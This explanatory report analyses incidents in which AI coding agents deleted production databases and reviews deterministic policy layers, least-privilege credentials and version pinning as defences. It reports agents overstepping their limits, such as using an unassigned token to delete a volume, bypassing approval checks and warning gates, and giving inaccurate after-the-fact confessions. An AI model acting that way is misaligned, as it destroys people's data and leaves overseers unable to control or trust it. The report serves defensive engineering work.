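Here `$1` was meant to stand for the folder to empty. The outer double quotes made the shell fill it in too early, when it had no value, so the command became `rm -rf /*`, which tries to delete everything on the machine. Single quotes around the inner command would have prevented this. The deletion also reached the attached Windows drives, and the society permanently lost about 15% of its archive.

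### The disputed AWS outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, went down in one of Amazon's 39 cloud regions. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that Kiro determined it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". They said the interruption lasted 13 hours.

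Amazon responded that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. A role (a named set of permissions) had the wrong settings, and Amazon says this could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. It also says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption and has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon does not dispute in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, and the Financial Times had already printed Amazon's explanation. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* describes how both accounts could be true. Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but here it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. The remaining dispute is over which of these facts to call the cause. Since neither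 account includes the instructions Kiro received, outsiders cannot tell whether the deletion was unauthorised.

The Financial Times also reported a second incident. Amazon calls the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company. In another statement, Amazon describes an outage in its retail business in which an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. That is a different kind of case because a person acted on the tool's advice.

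### What an agent's confession is worth

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. It replied with a list of the rules it had broken, which Crane presents as the agent "on the record, in writing". PC Gamer infers from the reply that the agent knew it was breaking its guidelines and went ahead anyway.

An agent's confession can't establish why it ran a harmful command. The model generates a confession from the conversation so far, as it does any other reply. That conversation includes the earlier commands and their results, which the confession may describe correctly, but not the internal calculations that led to a command. A model given a log of a disaster and an angry question will probably apologise whatever the cause was.

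Parts of these confessions are wrong or doubtful. Replit's agent wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database, which was false, and that it had "panicked", which nobody can check. The PocketOS agent quoted a rule against running destructive commands without an explicit request, but that rule applies to commands for git, a program that tracks versions of code, not to deleting a storage volume. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, it misjudged the effect, in addition to using a token that nobody had given it for the task. This is plausible, but the confession is the only evidence for it.

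What an agent writes before it acts is somewhat better evidence than what it writes afterwards. Grigorev's agent announced `terraform destroy` and gave a reason before running the command, so at least the reason wasn't made up to fit the outcome. The best evidence of what happened comes from outside the agent. Railway, for example, confirmed which request it had received and what kind of token came with it.

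### The argument from variability

Someone who blames these losses on non-determinism or drift has to argue roughly as follows:

1. The agent's behaviour varies between runs or drifts over time.
2. The variation includes destructive actions.
3. The agent's credential permits those actions.
4. Nothing outside the model stops them.
5. Nobody can undo the effect.

If all five premises hold, a long enough series of runs will almost certainly end in a lasting loss, even if the early runs go well. The table lists the supporting evidence from the five main cases.

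| Case | Sign that another run might have differed | Did the credential permit it? | Check outside the model | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit | The model had apparently changed | Yes, one database served every purpose | None that enforced the freeze | From a backup |
| AWS | None published | Yes, more than expected | Two approvals, which Kiro's permissions bypassed | After about 13 hours |
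| DataTalks.Club | The effect depended on which state file was in place | Yes | Grigorev, who let the command run | By AWS, after 24 hours |
| PocketOS | None published | Yes, account-wide | None on this route | By Railway, after about three days |
| Supabase | Other models had not done it | Yes, by the developer's choice | None | Mostly rebuilt |

The premise about credentials holds in every case, but the premise about outside checks fits some cases less well. Nothing enforced Lemkin's code freeze, which existed only as text given to the model. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent used a different route that had no delay. At DataTalks.Club, Grigorev was the check. He had stopped the agent once that evening, when it was creating resources he didn't expect, but he let it run `terraform destroy` because that sounded reasonable. An agent can also get past a check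 that does work. Prisma describes a request for a single new field that ended with 87 dropped tables, after the settings file pointed the tool at production. When one of the tool's warnings blocked a command, the error message included the option that would skip the warning.

In all four cases of data loss in the table, the data came back in full or in large part, so the claim that nobody can undo the effect is mostly false. Only the Mythic Society reports a large permanent loss. The weaker claim that the operator couldn't undo the effect quickly and with confidence still holds. Grigorev could not have restored the database alone, Crane waited days without knowing whether Railway could restore the data, and Lemkin nearly gave up on a rollback that would have worked. The delay left rental firms without bookings on a Saturday morning.

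Variation between runs has the least direct evidence as a cause of these accidents. Earlier experiments show that agents vary, and that some overstep in only a fraction of runs. But no one has reported recreating the starting conditions of any accident described here and rerunning the agent, so it is unknown whether the PocketOS agent would have deleted the volume in 1 run out of 100 or in all of them.

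The commands suggest that a small change could have made another run end differently. In the Supabase case, a harmless comparison and a wipe differed by one address in one argument. The difference was the type of quotation mark at the Mythic Society and two extra characters in Willison's example. Agents vary their arguments much more than their choice of tools, so it would be surprising if every rerun repeated these mistakes exactly. Variation between runs is therefore a plausible cause, but testing that would require rerunning the agents.

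The DataTalks.Club incident was different because the effect of `terraform destroy` depended on which state file it used. The command would have removed only the duplicates with the state file from that evening, but it removed the course platform because the agent had swapped in the old one. The agent's decision to swap the files may have varied from run to run, but the command's effect with a given state file was not random.

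For drift, the evidence is weaker still. Three cases involve a change of model:

- Before the Replit deletion, the service had apparently switched from Claude Opus 4 to the cheaper Sonnet 4, according to heise online. The Stack says only that Lemkin used a combination of the two.
- The Supabase developer wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 had never wiped the same project. However, the developer had chosen the new model deliberately, and probably gave it a different task.
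- Guillemot (2026), in *Bad news*, describes a session in which a safety classifier moved the work from Claude Fable to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. The last of these wrote a script that was supposed to delete only temporary files, and tested it by trying to delete Guillemot's home directory. The script did not prevent this, and he lost the contents of a development machine, though not a production system.

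Guillemot's case is the clearest example of a loss following a model change that the user did not ask for, but nobody knows whether Fable would have run the same test. There is no evidence in any of these cases that a silent model update by a provider caused a deletion.

### Whether permissions explain everything

Most of the people involved say, more simply, that the agents had more access than they needed and that no one had to confirm the deletions. Amazon says so about Kiro, Railway largely says so about PocketOS, and Grigorev writes that the database was too easy to delete. The Daily WTF, a site that collects programming disasters, strongly criticised PocketOS for storing a token with unrestricted access in its code. Grigorev argued on Rootly's podcast *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

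On this evidence, excessive permission was necessary for the loss of the PocketOS database, and randomness may have had nothing to do with it. If the token had allowed changes only to web domains, the agent could still have found it and sent the same request, but Railway would have refused the request and the database would have survived, whatever text the model generated. Making the model perfectly deterministic without restricting the token would have saved the database only if the action the agent always took happened to be harmless, and nobody knows whether it would have been.

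A defender of the variability argument can reply that permissions explain why the command worked, but not why sensible people left them in place. Railway's interface had always carried out any authenticated request at once, and automated scripts had relied on this. A broad token is a tolerable risk in a tested script, because the script sends the same requests each time, but it is much more dangerous when an agent can reach it. Trial runs can easily miss the danger. If an agent does something destructive in 1 run out of 100, there is an 82% chance that 20 trial runs will all go well. If Crane had seen the agent delete a volume in a rehearsal, he would presumably have removed the token.

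I find this reply partly convincing. It best fits the Replit case, since Lemkin worked with the agent for over a week before the deletion. It hardly fits the Supabase case, where the agent wiped the database about ten minutes into the session and there was no record of good runs with that model by which anyone could have been misled.

Another possible explanation for why earlier runs went well is that circumstances changed. The PocketOS agent searched for a token after it met a credential mismatch. If it had never met one before, even a fully deterministic agent would have looked safe until that Friday and surprised its operator just as much. More trials of the ordinary task would not have helped, but one trial with a deliberate mismatch would have.

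An engineer could distinguish between these explanations by copying the PocketOS setup with a disposable volume, including the mismatch and the misplaced token, and running the agent 100 times. If it deleted the volume every time, non-determinism played no significant part, and a single realistic rehearsal would have exposed the problem. If it deleted the volume in only three runs, the deletion that Friday was a matter of chance, although the token still made it possible. Until someone runs this test, the missing limits are the best-supported cause in all five cases, and variability is a plausible contributor.

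### Whether people make the same mistakes

Engineers deleted production databases long before agents existed, and one reader asked Grigorev whether he would also have written a blog post if he had run the wrong command himself. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* describes an accident, unrelated to AI agents, in which Google Cloud deleted the systems of the pension fund UniSuper. The deletion affected up to 615,000 members, but UniSuper had kept backups elsewhere. If people make the same mistakes, the agent's non-determinism may seem irrelevant.

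Abdelwahab thinks agents differ from people in important ways. A person who types a command usually knows why, and knows that production is different even when the software treats it like any other environment. Agents work faster and take more steps. Abdelwahab also says that a person who realises they have made a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going.

The cases only partly support this. Few engineers would respond to a login problem in staging by taking a token from an unrelated file and deleting a storage volume. But the Supabase agent stopped and reported the damage. At the Mythic Society, the agent reportedly tried to kill its own runaway command, and a safety classifier blocked the attempt twice. Claude also advised Grigorev to keep his two projects separate.

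Nobody can tell from these reports whether agents destroy data more often than engineers do without knowing how many comparable tasks each has carried out. Engineers also destroy data by mistake, so many of the remedies will be old ones, such as limits on access and tested backups. But variability still matters. An engineer who has just deleted a database by mistake is likely to be careful about that command for years, while an agent may start its next session with no memory of the accident. Many other customers also use the same model and have never heard of the accident.

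### Counting the incidents

Public lists of AI incidents are the nearest thing to a count of such changes, but they can't provide a rate. The AI Incident Database lists DataTalks.Club, PocketOS and the Supabase case as incidents 1424, 1469 and 1676. Its numbering covers AI incidents of every kind, including car crashes and copyright disputes, so the gaps between these numbers don't show how many databases agents deleted in those months.

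The AI Incident Database normally gives an accident its own entry only if it has been reported elsewhere. Accidents are therefore more likely to be listed when the people affected write about them publicly, as Lemkin, Crane and Grigorev did. The AWS outage became widely known only because employees talked to a newspaper. Smaller losses can easily go unlisted. In *Critical Bug Report*, a post on a Google forum, a user describes how Google's coding tool Antigravity, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, wiped a Supabase database while trying to reset an administrator's password. The user had only a few active clients, and the post might never have attracted a reporter. The AI Incident Database also groups similar cases as "variants" of the first one reported, which reduces the number of separate entries.

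All this suggests that the lists miss many incidents. They also overrepresent strange and dramatic ones, since an agent's written confession makes a better story than a missing audit trigger. Harmless unauthorised actions are likely the most underreported, because often nobody notices them.

The number of reports is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. The Supabase entry has three, but one is the developer's own Reddit post and the other two are write-ups of the same accident. Descriptions can also be wrong or incomplete. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got the data back. Its *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports significant data loss without mentioning the recovery. The OECD labels both texts as AI-generated. A researcher who counted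 permanent losses from such summaries could miscount two of the best-known cases.

The lists also don't show which models are safest. Claude models appear in most of the cases above, but programmers use them heavily, and none of the reports gives the number of sessions that ended without an accident. A heavily used agent that deletes a database once in 10 million sessions could appear in more reports than a rarely used one that deletes a database once in a thousand.

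## Deterministic policy layers between the agent and the system

If missing limits are the best-supported cause of these losses, the obvious remedy is to set limits the model can't change. A deterministic policy layer is ordinary code between an agent and the systems it acts on. The model proposes an action, and fixed rules allow it, refuse it or hold it until a person decides. The agent's proposals still vary from run to run, but fewer of them take effect.

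### Rules in a prompt and rules in code

An instruction such as "Do not change production data" is part of the model's input, so it shifts the probabilities of the tokens that follow. It may make a forbidden command much rarer, but it can't rule it out. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) gives an example from a simulated online shop, where the system prompt allowed refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card. A customer who had paid by credit card insisted on PayPal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send the refund there.

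A rule in code works out its verdict from the proposed call and some facts about it:

verdict = f(call, facts, rules)

A deterministic policy layer always gives the same verdict for the same inputs, regardless of the reasons the model generates for the call. An engineer can therefore test a given call once and rely on the result until someone edits the rules. Agent Script, Salesforce's language for defining agents, separates instructions that run as code without the model from text instructions that the model interprets.

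The difference between fixed code and a language-model judge is largest when an agent retries a refused call. Suppose the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly allowing a forbidden call. If the agent proposes that call ten times and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it gets through at least once is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Fixed code that refuses the call once will refuse it all ten times. In an experiment in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a gate refused 63 tool calls across 29 conversation turns, and the agent tried again in 22 of those turns.

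### One call, from proposal to verdict

Suppose the agent in the duplicate-rows example proposes to delete keys 90001 to 90400 from staging, and a policy layer intercepts the proposal.

1. The model returns a tool call that names `run_sql`, the staging database and the `DELETE` statement.
2. The harness passes the call to the policy layer instead of running it.
3. The layer collects the facts that its rules need. It looks up which database the address belongs to and parses the statement to see what kind of command it is.
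4. The layer applies the rules.
5. If the rules allow the call, the layer runs it with a credential that the model never receives. Otherwise it waits for a person, or returns a refusal to the model as the tool's result.

Srinivasan, in *A Methodology for Selecting and Composing Runtime Architecture Patterns*, describes this boundary as a contract with four parts: a proposer, a verifier, a commit step and a reject signal. The model is the proposer, the rules are the verifier, and running the statement is the commit step. The reject signal is easy to neglect. If the refusal contains only "error", the agent may treat it like the rejected login and look for another way in. It is more useful to return the rule that blocked the statement, along with a permitted alternative.

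A small policy for the duplicate-rows task could look like this. The layer checks the rules in order and applies the first one that matches.

```
1. database is not staging                        -> refuse
2. SELECT                                         -> allow
3. DELETE or UPDATE that affects up to 500 rows   -> allow
4. DELETE or UPDATE that affects more than 500    -> ask a person
5. DROP, ALTER or TRUNCATE                        -> ask a person
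6. anything else                                  -> refuse
```

The layer can apply the row limit by running the statement inside a transaction, reading the row count the database returns, and committing the change if the count is within the limit or rolling it back if not. The staging table holds 800 rows, 400 of them duplicates.

| Proposed call | Rule | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the duplicates on staging | 2 | It runs |
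| Delete keys 90001 to 90400 on staging | 3 | It runs and removes 400 rows |
| `DELETE FROM customers;` on staging | 4 | The layer counts 800 rows, undoes the deletion and asks |
| Drop the table on staging | 5 | The layer asks |
| Delete keys 90001 to 90400 on production | 1 | The layer refuses |

Under this policy, 90 of the 100 invented runs in March finish, 9 wait for a person's approval and 1 is refused. With the June figures, the numbers are 60, 37 and 3. The policy doesn't prevent the drift, but much of it now shows up as extra requests for approval, which an engineer is likely to notice.

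### Credentials and database permissions

The oldest form of policy layer is the database's own permission system. The principle of *least privilege* is to give each credential only the permissions that its task needs. In PostgreSQL, the cleanup task needs one line:

`GRANT SELECT, DELETE ON customers TO cleanup_agent;`

If `cleanup_agent` has no other permissions and doesn't own the table, the database won't let it drop the table or update a row. This holds for every program that logs in with that credential, including ones the agent writes, whereas a check inside the harness covers only calls made through the harness.

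However, PostgreSQL's `GRANT` can't limit how many rows a statement affects, so the line above lets the agent delete one customer or all of them. It also doesn't restrict other credentials that the agent might find, as the PocketOS deletion showed. The production credential should therefore not be anywhere that the agent can read, and the policy layer should hold the staging credential. If the agent has its own copy of the staging credential, it can connect to the database directly and bypass all six rules.

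### Rules and schemas for single calls

Several systems let operators write finer rules about each call. A rule in AgentSpec has a trigger, a condition and a response, as Kamath and colleagues describe it. For example, the trigger could be any call to `run_sql`, the condition that the target is production, and the response a refusal. Progent controls which tools an agent may use in a similar way, and a language model can rewrite its rules during a task. Amazon's agent service, AgentCore, checks tool calls against rules in Cedar, a language for permissions. A Cedar rule for the example might be:

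`forbid(principal, action == Action::"run_sql", resource == Database::"production");`

Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a `forbid` overrides any number of permits. When several people write rules, none of them can cancel a ban on production changes by adding a permit elsewhere.

Another kind of check uses a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the arguments a tool accepts. A schema can require a number between 90001 and 90400, for instance. It helps little with `run_sql`, because a disastrous SQL statement is still valid text. If the operator replaces `run_sql` with a narrow tool such as `delete_customers(first_key, last_key)`, the schema can check both keys, and the agent can no longer issue `DROP TABLE`. In *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026) use this approach for a chemistry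 database. They generate tools from a formal description of the field, build its constraints into the tools, and make those tools the only way to add or change a record.

A call can fit its schema and still fail to run, or run but not be the call the task needs. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes between whether the arguments are well formed and whether the call can run. For example, a file path may have the right format but point to nothing.

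Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of system in *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly*. In a *schema-described* system, the model is given schemas that define what its tools accept, but it still has some way to act without being checked against them. In a *schema-gated* system, nothing runs unless it passes that check. They reviewed 20 systems and found only two that combined flexible conversation with a strict gate: OpenAI's tool calling in strict mode and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Language models assigned the scores behind this result, so it is a rough guide.

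Strickland and colleagues also want to check the whole sequence of steps before the first one runs. Suppose the agent looks for duplicates in a table called `customers_old` and then deletes the keys it found from `customers`. Each call is valid on its own, but together they delete the wrong rows. A gate that requires both steps to use the same table could catch this. This is so far only a design, and Strickland and colleagues call testing it their most pressing task.

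### Rules about order and state

Some rules depend on what the agent did earlier. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, use an airline's rule that an agent must check whether a passenger has already flown before it cancels a reservation. Slightly simplified, the rule is:

for every cancellation c, there is an earlier check k with reservation(k) = reservation(c) and result(k) = "not flown"

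A layer can enforce this only if it keeps a record of earlier calls and their results. Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, which keeps such a record and can also query the current state of the data. Before a tool runs, a theorem prover checks whether adding the proposed call to the record would break a rule. With an open-weight model, Agent-C runs this check while the model is still writing the call. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C goes back a few tokens and makes the model generate different ones. With a commercial model, Agent-C can check only the finished call and must request a new one if it would break a rule.

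Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 tasks in the simulated shop and 50 in a simulated airline, with a language model playing the customer. Every agent had the same policies. In the shop, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B followed them in 38% of tasks with no guard, 84% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. It completed 26%, 37% and 53% of the tasks respectively without breaking a rule. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance rose from 93% to 100%, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 77% to 80%. In another 17 shop tasks, the customer wanted something forbidden. Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 29% of these with no guard and in none with Agent-C.

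AgentSpec's rules are deterministic too, but a deterministic layer can enforce only what its rule language can express. Kamath and colleagues say AgentSpec's rules can't refer to the state of the data, such as who owns an order, which may explain its 84%.

Soteria, the system that He and colleagues built, adds a plan that the agent writes before it calls any tool, setting out the steps and branches it intends to follow. A program verifier then checks that each call would be valid, that the plan can't get stuck, and that no path through it breaks a rule. In one example, the verifier rejected a plan for cancelling a reservation because it checked the age of the booking but not whether any flights had already been taken. A monitor also checks each call while the agent works, because the agent may depart from its plan.

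The tests covered 207 tasks and four models, with one attempt per task. This table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6. The third benchmark, Toolathlon, consists of long tasks with files and documents.

| Benchmark | Guard | Tasks completed | Completed without a violation | Violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline, 50 tasks | None | 64% | 52% | 11 |
| | AgentSpec | 62% | 56% | 7 |
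| | Soteria | 88% | 88% | 0 |
| Retail, 114 tasks | None | 54% | 47% | 17 |
| | AgentSpec | 45% | 38% | 13 |
| | Soteria | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Toolathlon, 43 tasks | None | 30% | 12% | 34 |
| | AgentSpec | 28% | 9% | 30 |
| | Soteria | 19% | 19% | 0 |

Much of Soteria's gain in completed tasks probably comes from the plans, which guide the agent through standard procedures that He and colleagues prepared in advance. The monitor removes the violations by checking the agent's calls, because an agent with a good plan can still break rules. On the airline tasks, Gemini 3 Flash with verified plans and no monitor broke rules 22 times. It completed 62% of the tasks, but only 38% without a violation. With the monitor, it also completed 62%, with no violations.

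The zeros in the last column show that the monitor enforces its rules, but they can't show that the rules match the airline's policy. He and colleagues wrote those rules themselves and counted only violations of them. Writing the rules took a few hours per benchmark, and while auditing the results they found and fixed some that they had encoded wrongly and added others that they had omitted. An operator of a live system might discover such errors only after an accident.

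Neither experiment ran SQL on a live database, which is typical of the field. Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers on building agents and found that controlled tests were common but evidence from sustained operation was limited.

### Standard places to put a check

An operator who uses three agent products may have to connect the same rules in three different ways. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is meant to fix this. It defines hooks, which are set points where an agent platform pauses and hands control to outside code. This code, called a Guardian, can allow, deny, modify, escalate or defer an action. The standard began as an open-source project whose creators include the technical chief of the security company Zenity. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), an open-source security community, announced on 1 September 2026 that the standard had been donated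 to it. The standard was still at version 0.1 in October 2026.

Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials. It also covers what should happen if the check fails. According to Docs.rs' *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, operators can write its rules in either of two policy languages, Cedar or Rego.

A standard hook makes a rule easier to install, but an engineer would still have to write the six lines of the example policy.

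### Whether controls make runs more alike

All these systems decide which actions may happen. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) tested whether controls also make repeated runs more similar. Dhage gave two small open-weight models two tasks, calculating expected losses on 12 loans and classifying 10 contract clauses. The agent had to follow four steps in a fixed order, with one permitted tool at each. The harness validated each result and allowed a limited number of retries. Dhage ran every combination 100 times and counted how many runs exactly matched the most common record.

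| Task | Model | No controls | First controls | With plan validation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loans | Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract | Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loans | Gemma-3-27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract | Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

The first controls made one combination significantly more repeatable and two significantly less. Dhage then also required the agent to submit a plan in a fixed format, and blocked all tool calls until the plan passed a check. With this added, three of the four combinations became fully repeatable. The results section gives 98% for the fourth, Qwen on the loans, where the model twice failed to call a tool, although the abstract reports full repeatability for all four.

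As Mandl and colleagues report, most controls gave mixed results until validated plans removed the remaining variance. Little of that variance was in the agent's actions. In successful runs, the tools, their order and the final output were almost identical even without any controls. The wording of the plan varied, for example "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another. Plan validation also replaced the model's text in the log with a standard list of steps, so some of the variation disappeared because the log no longer recorded it.

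The study is a good reason not to rely on a single repeatability score. It is weak evidence that such controls would make a database agent's commands more consistent, because both tasks had only one correct tool at each step. The agent never had a choice like the one between retrying a login and searching for another credential.

### Checking the result instead of every step

A layer that judges each call has to decide before the work is finished. For some tasks it is easier to let the agent work in isolation and then check what it produced. Mandl and colleagues call this arrangement a *Deterministic Envelope*:

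accepted state → free work by the agent → exit check → new accepted state

The agent may take a different path on every run inside the envelope, but its result is accepted only if it passes the exit check, which tests it against conditions set in advance. Later work never starts from a rejected result.

In the duplicate-rows example, the agent could work on a copy of the staging database. The exit conditions might be that exactly 400 customers remain, that they match the testers' file, that no other table has changed, and that every trigger is still there. The run that deletes by key would pass, but the run that drops and reloads the table would fail because the audit trigger is missing, and the real staging database would stay unchanged. Because the conditions don't mention `DROP TABLE`, they would also catch any other method that lost the trigger, and would accept one that restored it.

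An exit check can't protect the rows in the run that used the production credential, because they are gone before the check begins. Mandl and colleagues therefore require the operator to prevent, isolate or compensate for any effect outside the envelope. For a change that is both irreversible and hard to check, they recommend requiring human approval or not using a language model.

The agent must also be unable to change the conditions. In Mandl and colleagues' bank-account example, the agent has no write access to the acceptance tests, and one of the conditions is that the tests are unchanged. The exit check in that example rejects a run for using a software library that isn't on the approved list, even though the code may well work.

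Coding products place their checks at different points. As of October 2026, Claude Code mostly checks individual actions, while GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on a separate branch of the code and can't merge its own changes, so a reviewer sees the finished result. The Deterministic Envelope is still only a concept. Mandl and colleagues say that nobody has tested it empirically and that it is still unknown whether it makes results more stable than using an agent without controls.

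In Compiled AI, a method by Trooskens and colleagues that Mandl and colleagues describe briefly, a language model writes a program once, someone validates it, and the program then runs without a model. If testers load duplicate rows every month, an engineer could have an agent write a cleanup script, then test the script and schedule it. The script has no run-to-run variation from a model and doesn't drift when a provider updates one. But it can't adapt if the keys written into it later belong to real customers.

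### What the example policy lets through

The six rules stop the worst run in the example, but some harmful calls pass all of them. Suppose the original 400 customers in staging have keys 1 to 400, and the agent sends this:

`UPDATE customers SET email = NULL WHERE id <= 400;`

Rule 3 allows this `UPDATE` because it runs on staging and affects 400 rows, so the original customers lose their email addresses. A database constraint that forbids empty email fields would stop this statement, but not `SET email = 'unknown'`. Denying the agent permission to update the email column would stop both, provided that no task needs to change emails. A rule can also block a change the user wants. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) points out that deleting records looks dangerous but may be what a user meant by "clean up my test data". A rule based on command types can't distinguish this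 cleanup from a harmful deletion, because the difference is in the purpose.

The row limit applies to each statement separately, so an agent can empty the 800-row table with two deletions of 400 rows. A running total of deleted rows for the whole task would catch this, but the layer would have to keep a record of earlier calls, as Agent-C does. The operator would also have to decide when to reset the total. If it resets with each session, an agent could still empty the table by splitting the deletions across two sessions.

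A record of earlier calls doesn't solve every problem of this kind. The gate in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* tracked which steps were complete but still let 36 errors through. When a user asked for a step whose prerequisites were missing, the agent carried out the prerequisites and then the step. Each call was valid when the agent made it, but nobody had asked for the extra ones. Permissions that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination, as when an agent reads customers' personal data and then emails someone outside the company.

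Some destructive actions can get past the rules. The example policy checks only SQL, so it cannot block a request to the cloud provider to delete the disk the database is on. Even within SQL, `SELECT purge_customers();` passes as a read under rule 2, though the function may delete every row. Database permissions often block the function call, but only a restriction on the cloud credential can stop the request to the provider.

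Deterministic rules also give wrong results when their inputs are wrong. If someone enters the production address in the list of staging databases, rule 1 wrongly passes every call to production. It is safer to identify the environment by something hard to mislabel, such as a network that cannot reach production. A marker stored inside the database is less safe, because anyone who builds a new production database from a copy of staging copies the marker too. Codex's approval requirement for tool calls labeled "destructive" has a similar weakness, because it doesn't help if a tool's developer forgot the label.

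Finally, another model may write the rules or apply them. If a model writes a rule once and a person reviews it, the rule is as deterministic as any other. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn the shop's written policy into formal rules. On the shop tasks, one small model got the same results with these rules as with the handwritten ones, with 100% compliance and 42% of tasks completed. This is encouraging, but the shop already had a clear written policy, and many teams have none for their database.

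Using a model to judge every call reintroduces randomness. Kamath and colleagues tested DynaGuard, a model that checks whether each action complies with a policy written in English. DynaGuard let one agent cancel another customer's reservation. *VReAct* (2026) sensibly proposes running fixed checks first and having a model judge only the calls that pass. The model can then refuse more calls but can't approve one that the fixed checks refused. Mandl and colleagues leave open when a model's check is reliable enough to serve as an exit check.

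### The cost in blocked work

A policy that blocked everything would have no violations, so the amount of legitimate work that gets done matters as much as the number of violations. The example policy would delay a legitimate cleanup of 600 duplicates, and rule 6 would block a harmless request to add an index.

In the Soteria tests, Opus 4.6 completed 61 retail tasks with no guard and 51 with AgentSpec. Each task was attempted only once, so part of this gap could be due to chance. The drop was larger with DynaGuard. Qwen3-32B completed 10% of the shop tasks without breaking a rule when it used this guard, compared with 26% with no guard.

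With two of the four models, the agent completed fewer Toolathlon tasks under Soteria than without it. For Opus 4.6 the number fell from 13 to 8, but only 5 of the original 13 had been free of violations. Whether this is a loss depends on how much the operator values the rules, one of which required the agent to read every file back after writing it. An operator who considers that rule essential gained three tasks completed without violations, while one who considers it a formality may have lost five completed tasks for little benefit.

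Checks can also add time and cost. Agent-C increased the average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds with Qwen3-32B. With Opus 4.6, Soteria raised the cost of an airline task from $0.32 to $0.80 because it made a new plan at every turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, where one plan was enough, it cut the cost from $0.97 to $0.43. Compared with no controls, the full set of controls in Dhage's study made Qwen 14% to 25% faster and Gemma 41% to 47% slower. Simple rules like the six in the example need no model or theorem prover, so they should add very little delay.

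A policy layer can also fail. If it refuses every call it can't evaluate (*failing closed*), an outage of the policy server stops all the agents. If it allows those calls, the database is unprotected during the outage. Failing closed is usually the better choice for write access to production.

Small error rates add up over a task. If a policy wrongly stops 0.5% of legitimate calls, an average task has ten calls, and the errors are independent, about 5% of tasks will have at least one wrong refusal or unnecessary request for approval. At a company that runs 500 agent tasks a day, this would interrupt about 24 tasks daily, and engineers might soon loosen the rules.

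Because the verdicts are deterministic, an operator can estimate how many legitimate calls a new policy would block by running last month's recorded calls through it before switching it on. This replay needs no model and changes no data, but the log must include the facts that the rules check, such as the number of rows each statement affected. The replay can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

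## Version pinning and testing before an update

A policy layer limits what an agent can do, but it doesn't stop the agent's behaviour from changing. Operators can prevent some changes by *pinning*, which means setting each part of the agent to an exact version and turning off automatic updates. An engineer can then test a new version before it gets access to a live system.

### What an operator can pin

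Besides the model, an operator can pin the reasoning setting, the system prompt, the harness release and the tool definitions. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own servers can also pin the weight files, the serving program and the type of chip.

The harness release matters because the harness adds a lot of text to each request, and a new release can change any of it while the model's name stays the same. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, recorded what coding agents send from the command line. By default, Anthropic's client added a system prompt of 17,766 characters and 30 tool definitions. OpenAI's Codex added an agent prompt of 21,335 characters, a further message of 6,718 characters and 8 tools.

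A version record for the duplicate-rows agent might look like this (the values are invented):

| Part | Recorded value |
| --- | --- |
| Model | `model-x-2026-02-10`, from its developer's own service |
| Reasoning | Set to low; median of 310 reasoning tokens per reply |
| System prompt | Revision 14, with its hash |
| Harness | Release 3.4.1, automatic updates off |
| Tool definitions | `run_sql` and `read_file`, with a hash of each |
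| Memory between sessions | Off |
| Policy rules | Revision 2, six rules |
| Test database | Staging copy of 1 March, 800 customers |
| Last test | 12 March, 100 runs: 90 deleted by key, 9 rebuilt the table, 1 used the production credential |

A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice any edit to the file changes it. Hashes are especially useful for tool definitions that come from an outside server, because the operator can't pin them. The harness can check the hashes at the start of each session and stop if one has changed.

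### Aliases and snapshots in practice

A model name can be an alias, which the provider may redirect to newer models, or a snapshot, which is meant to refer to one fixed model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviews what nine model providers publish about their versions.

| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
| --- | --- |
| Offers dated or otherwise versioned names | 9 |
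| Documents a name that customers can pin | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias now means | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot in its safety evaluation | 1, in part |
| Lets an outsider verify that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

Customers can't always tell an alias from a snapshot by its name. Anthropic's snapshot names have not included a date since the Claude 4.6 generation. Abraham and Bucknall explain this, but elsewhere they give `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an example of an alias.

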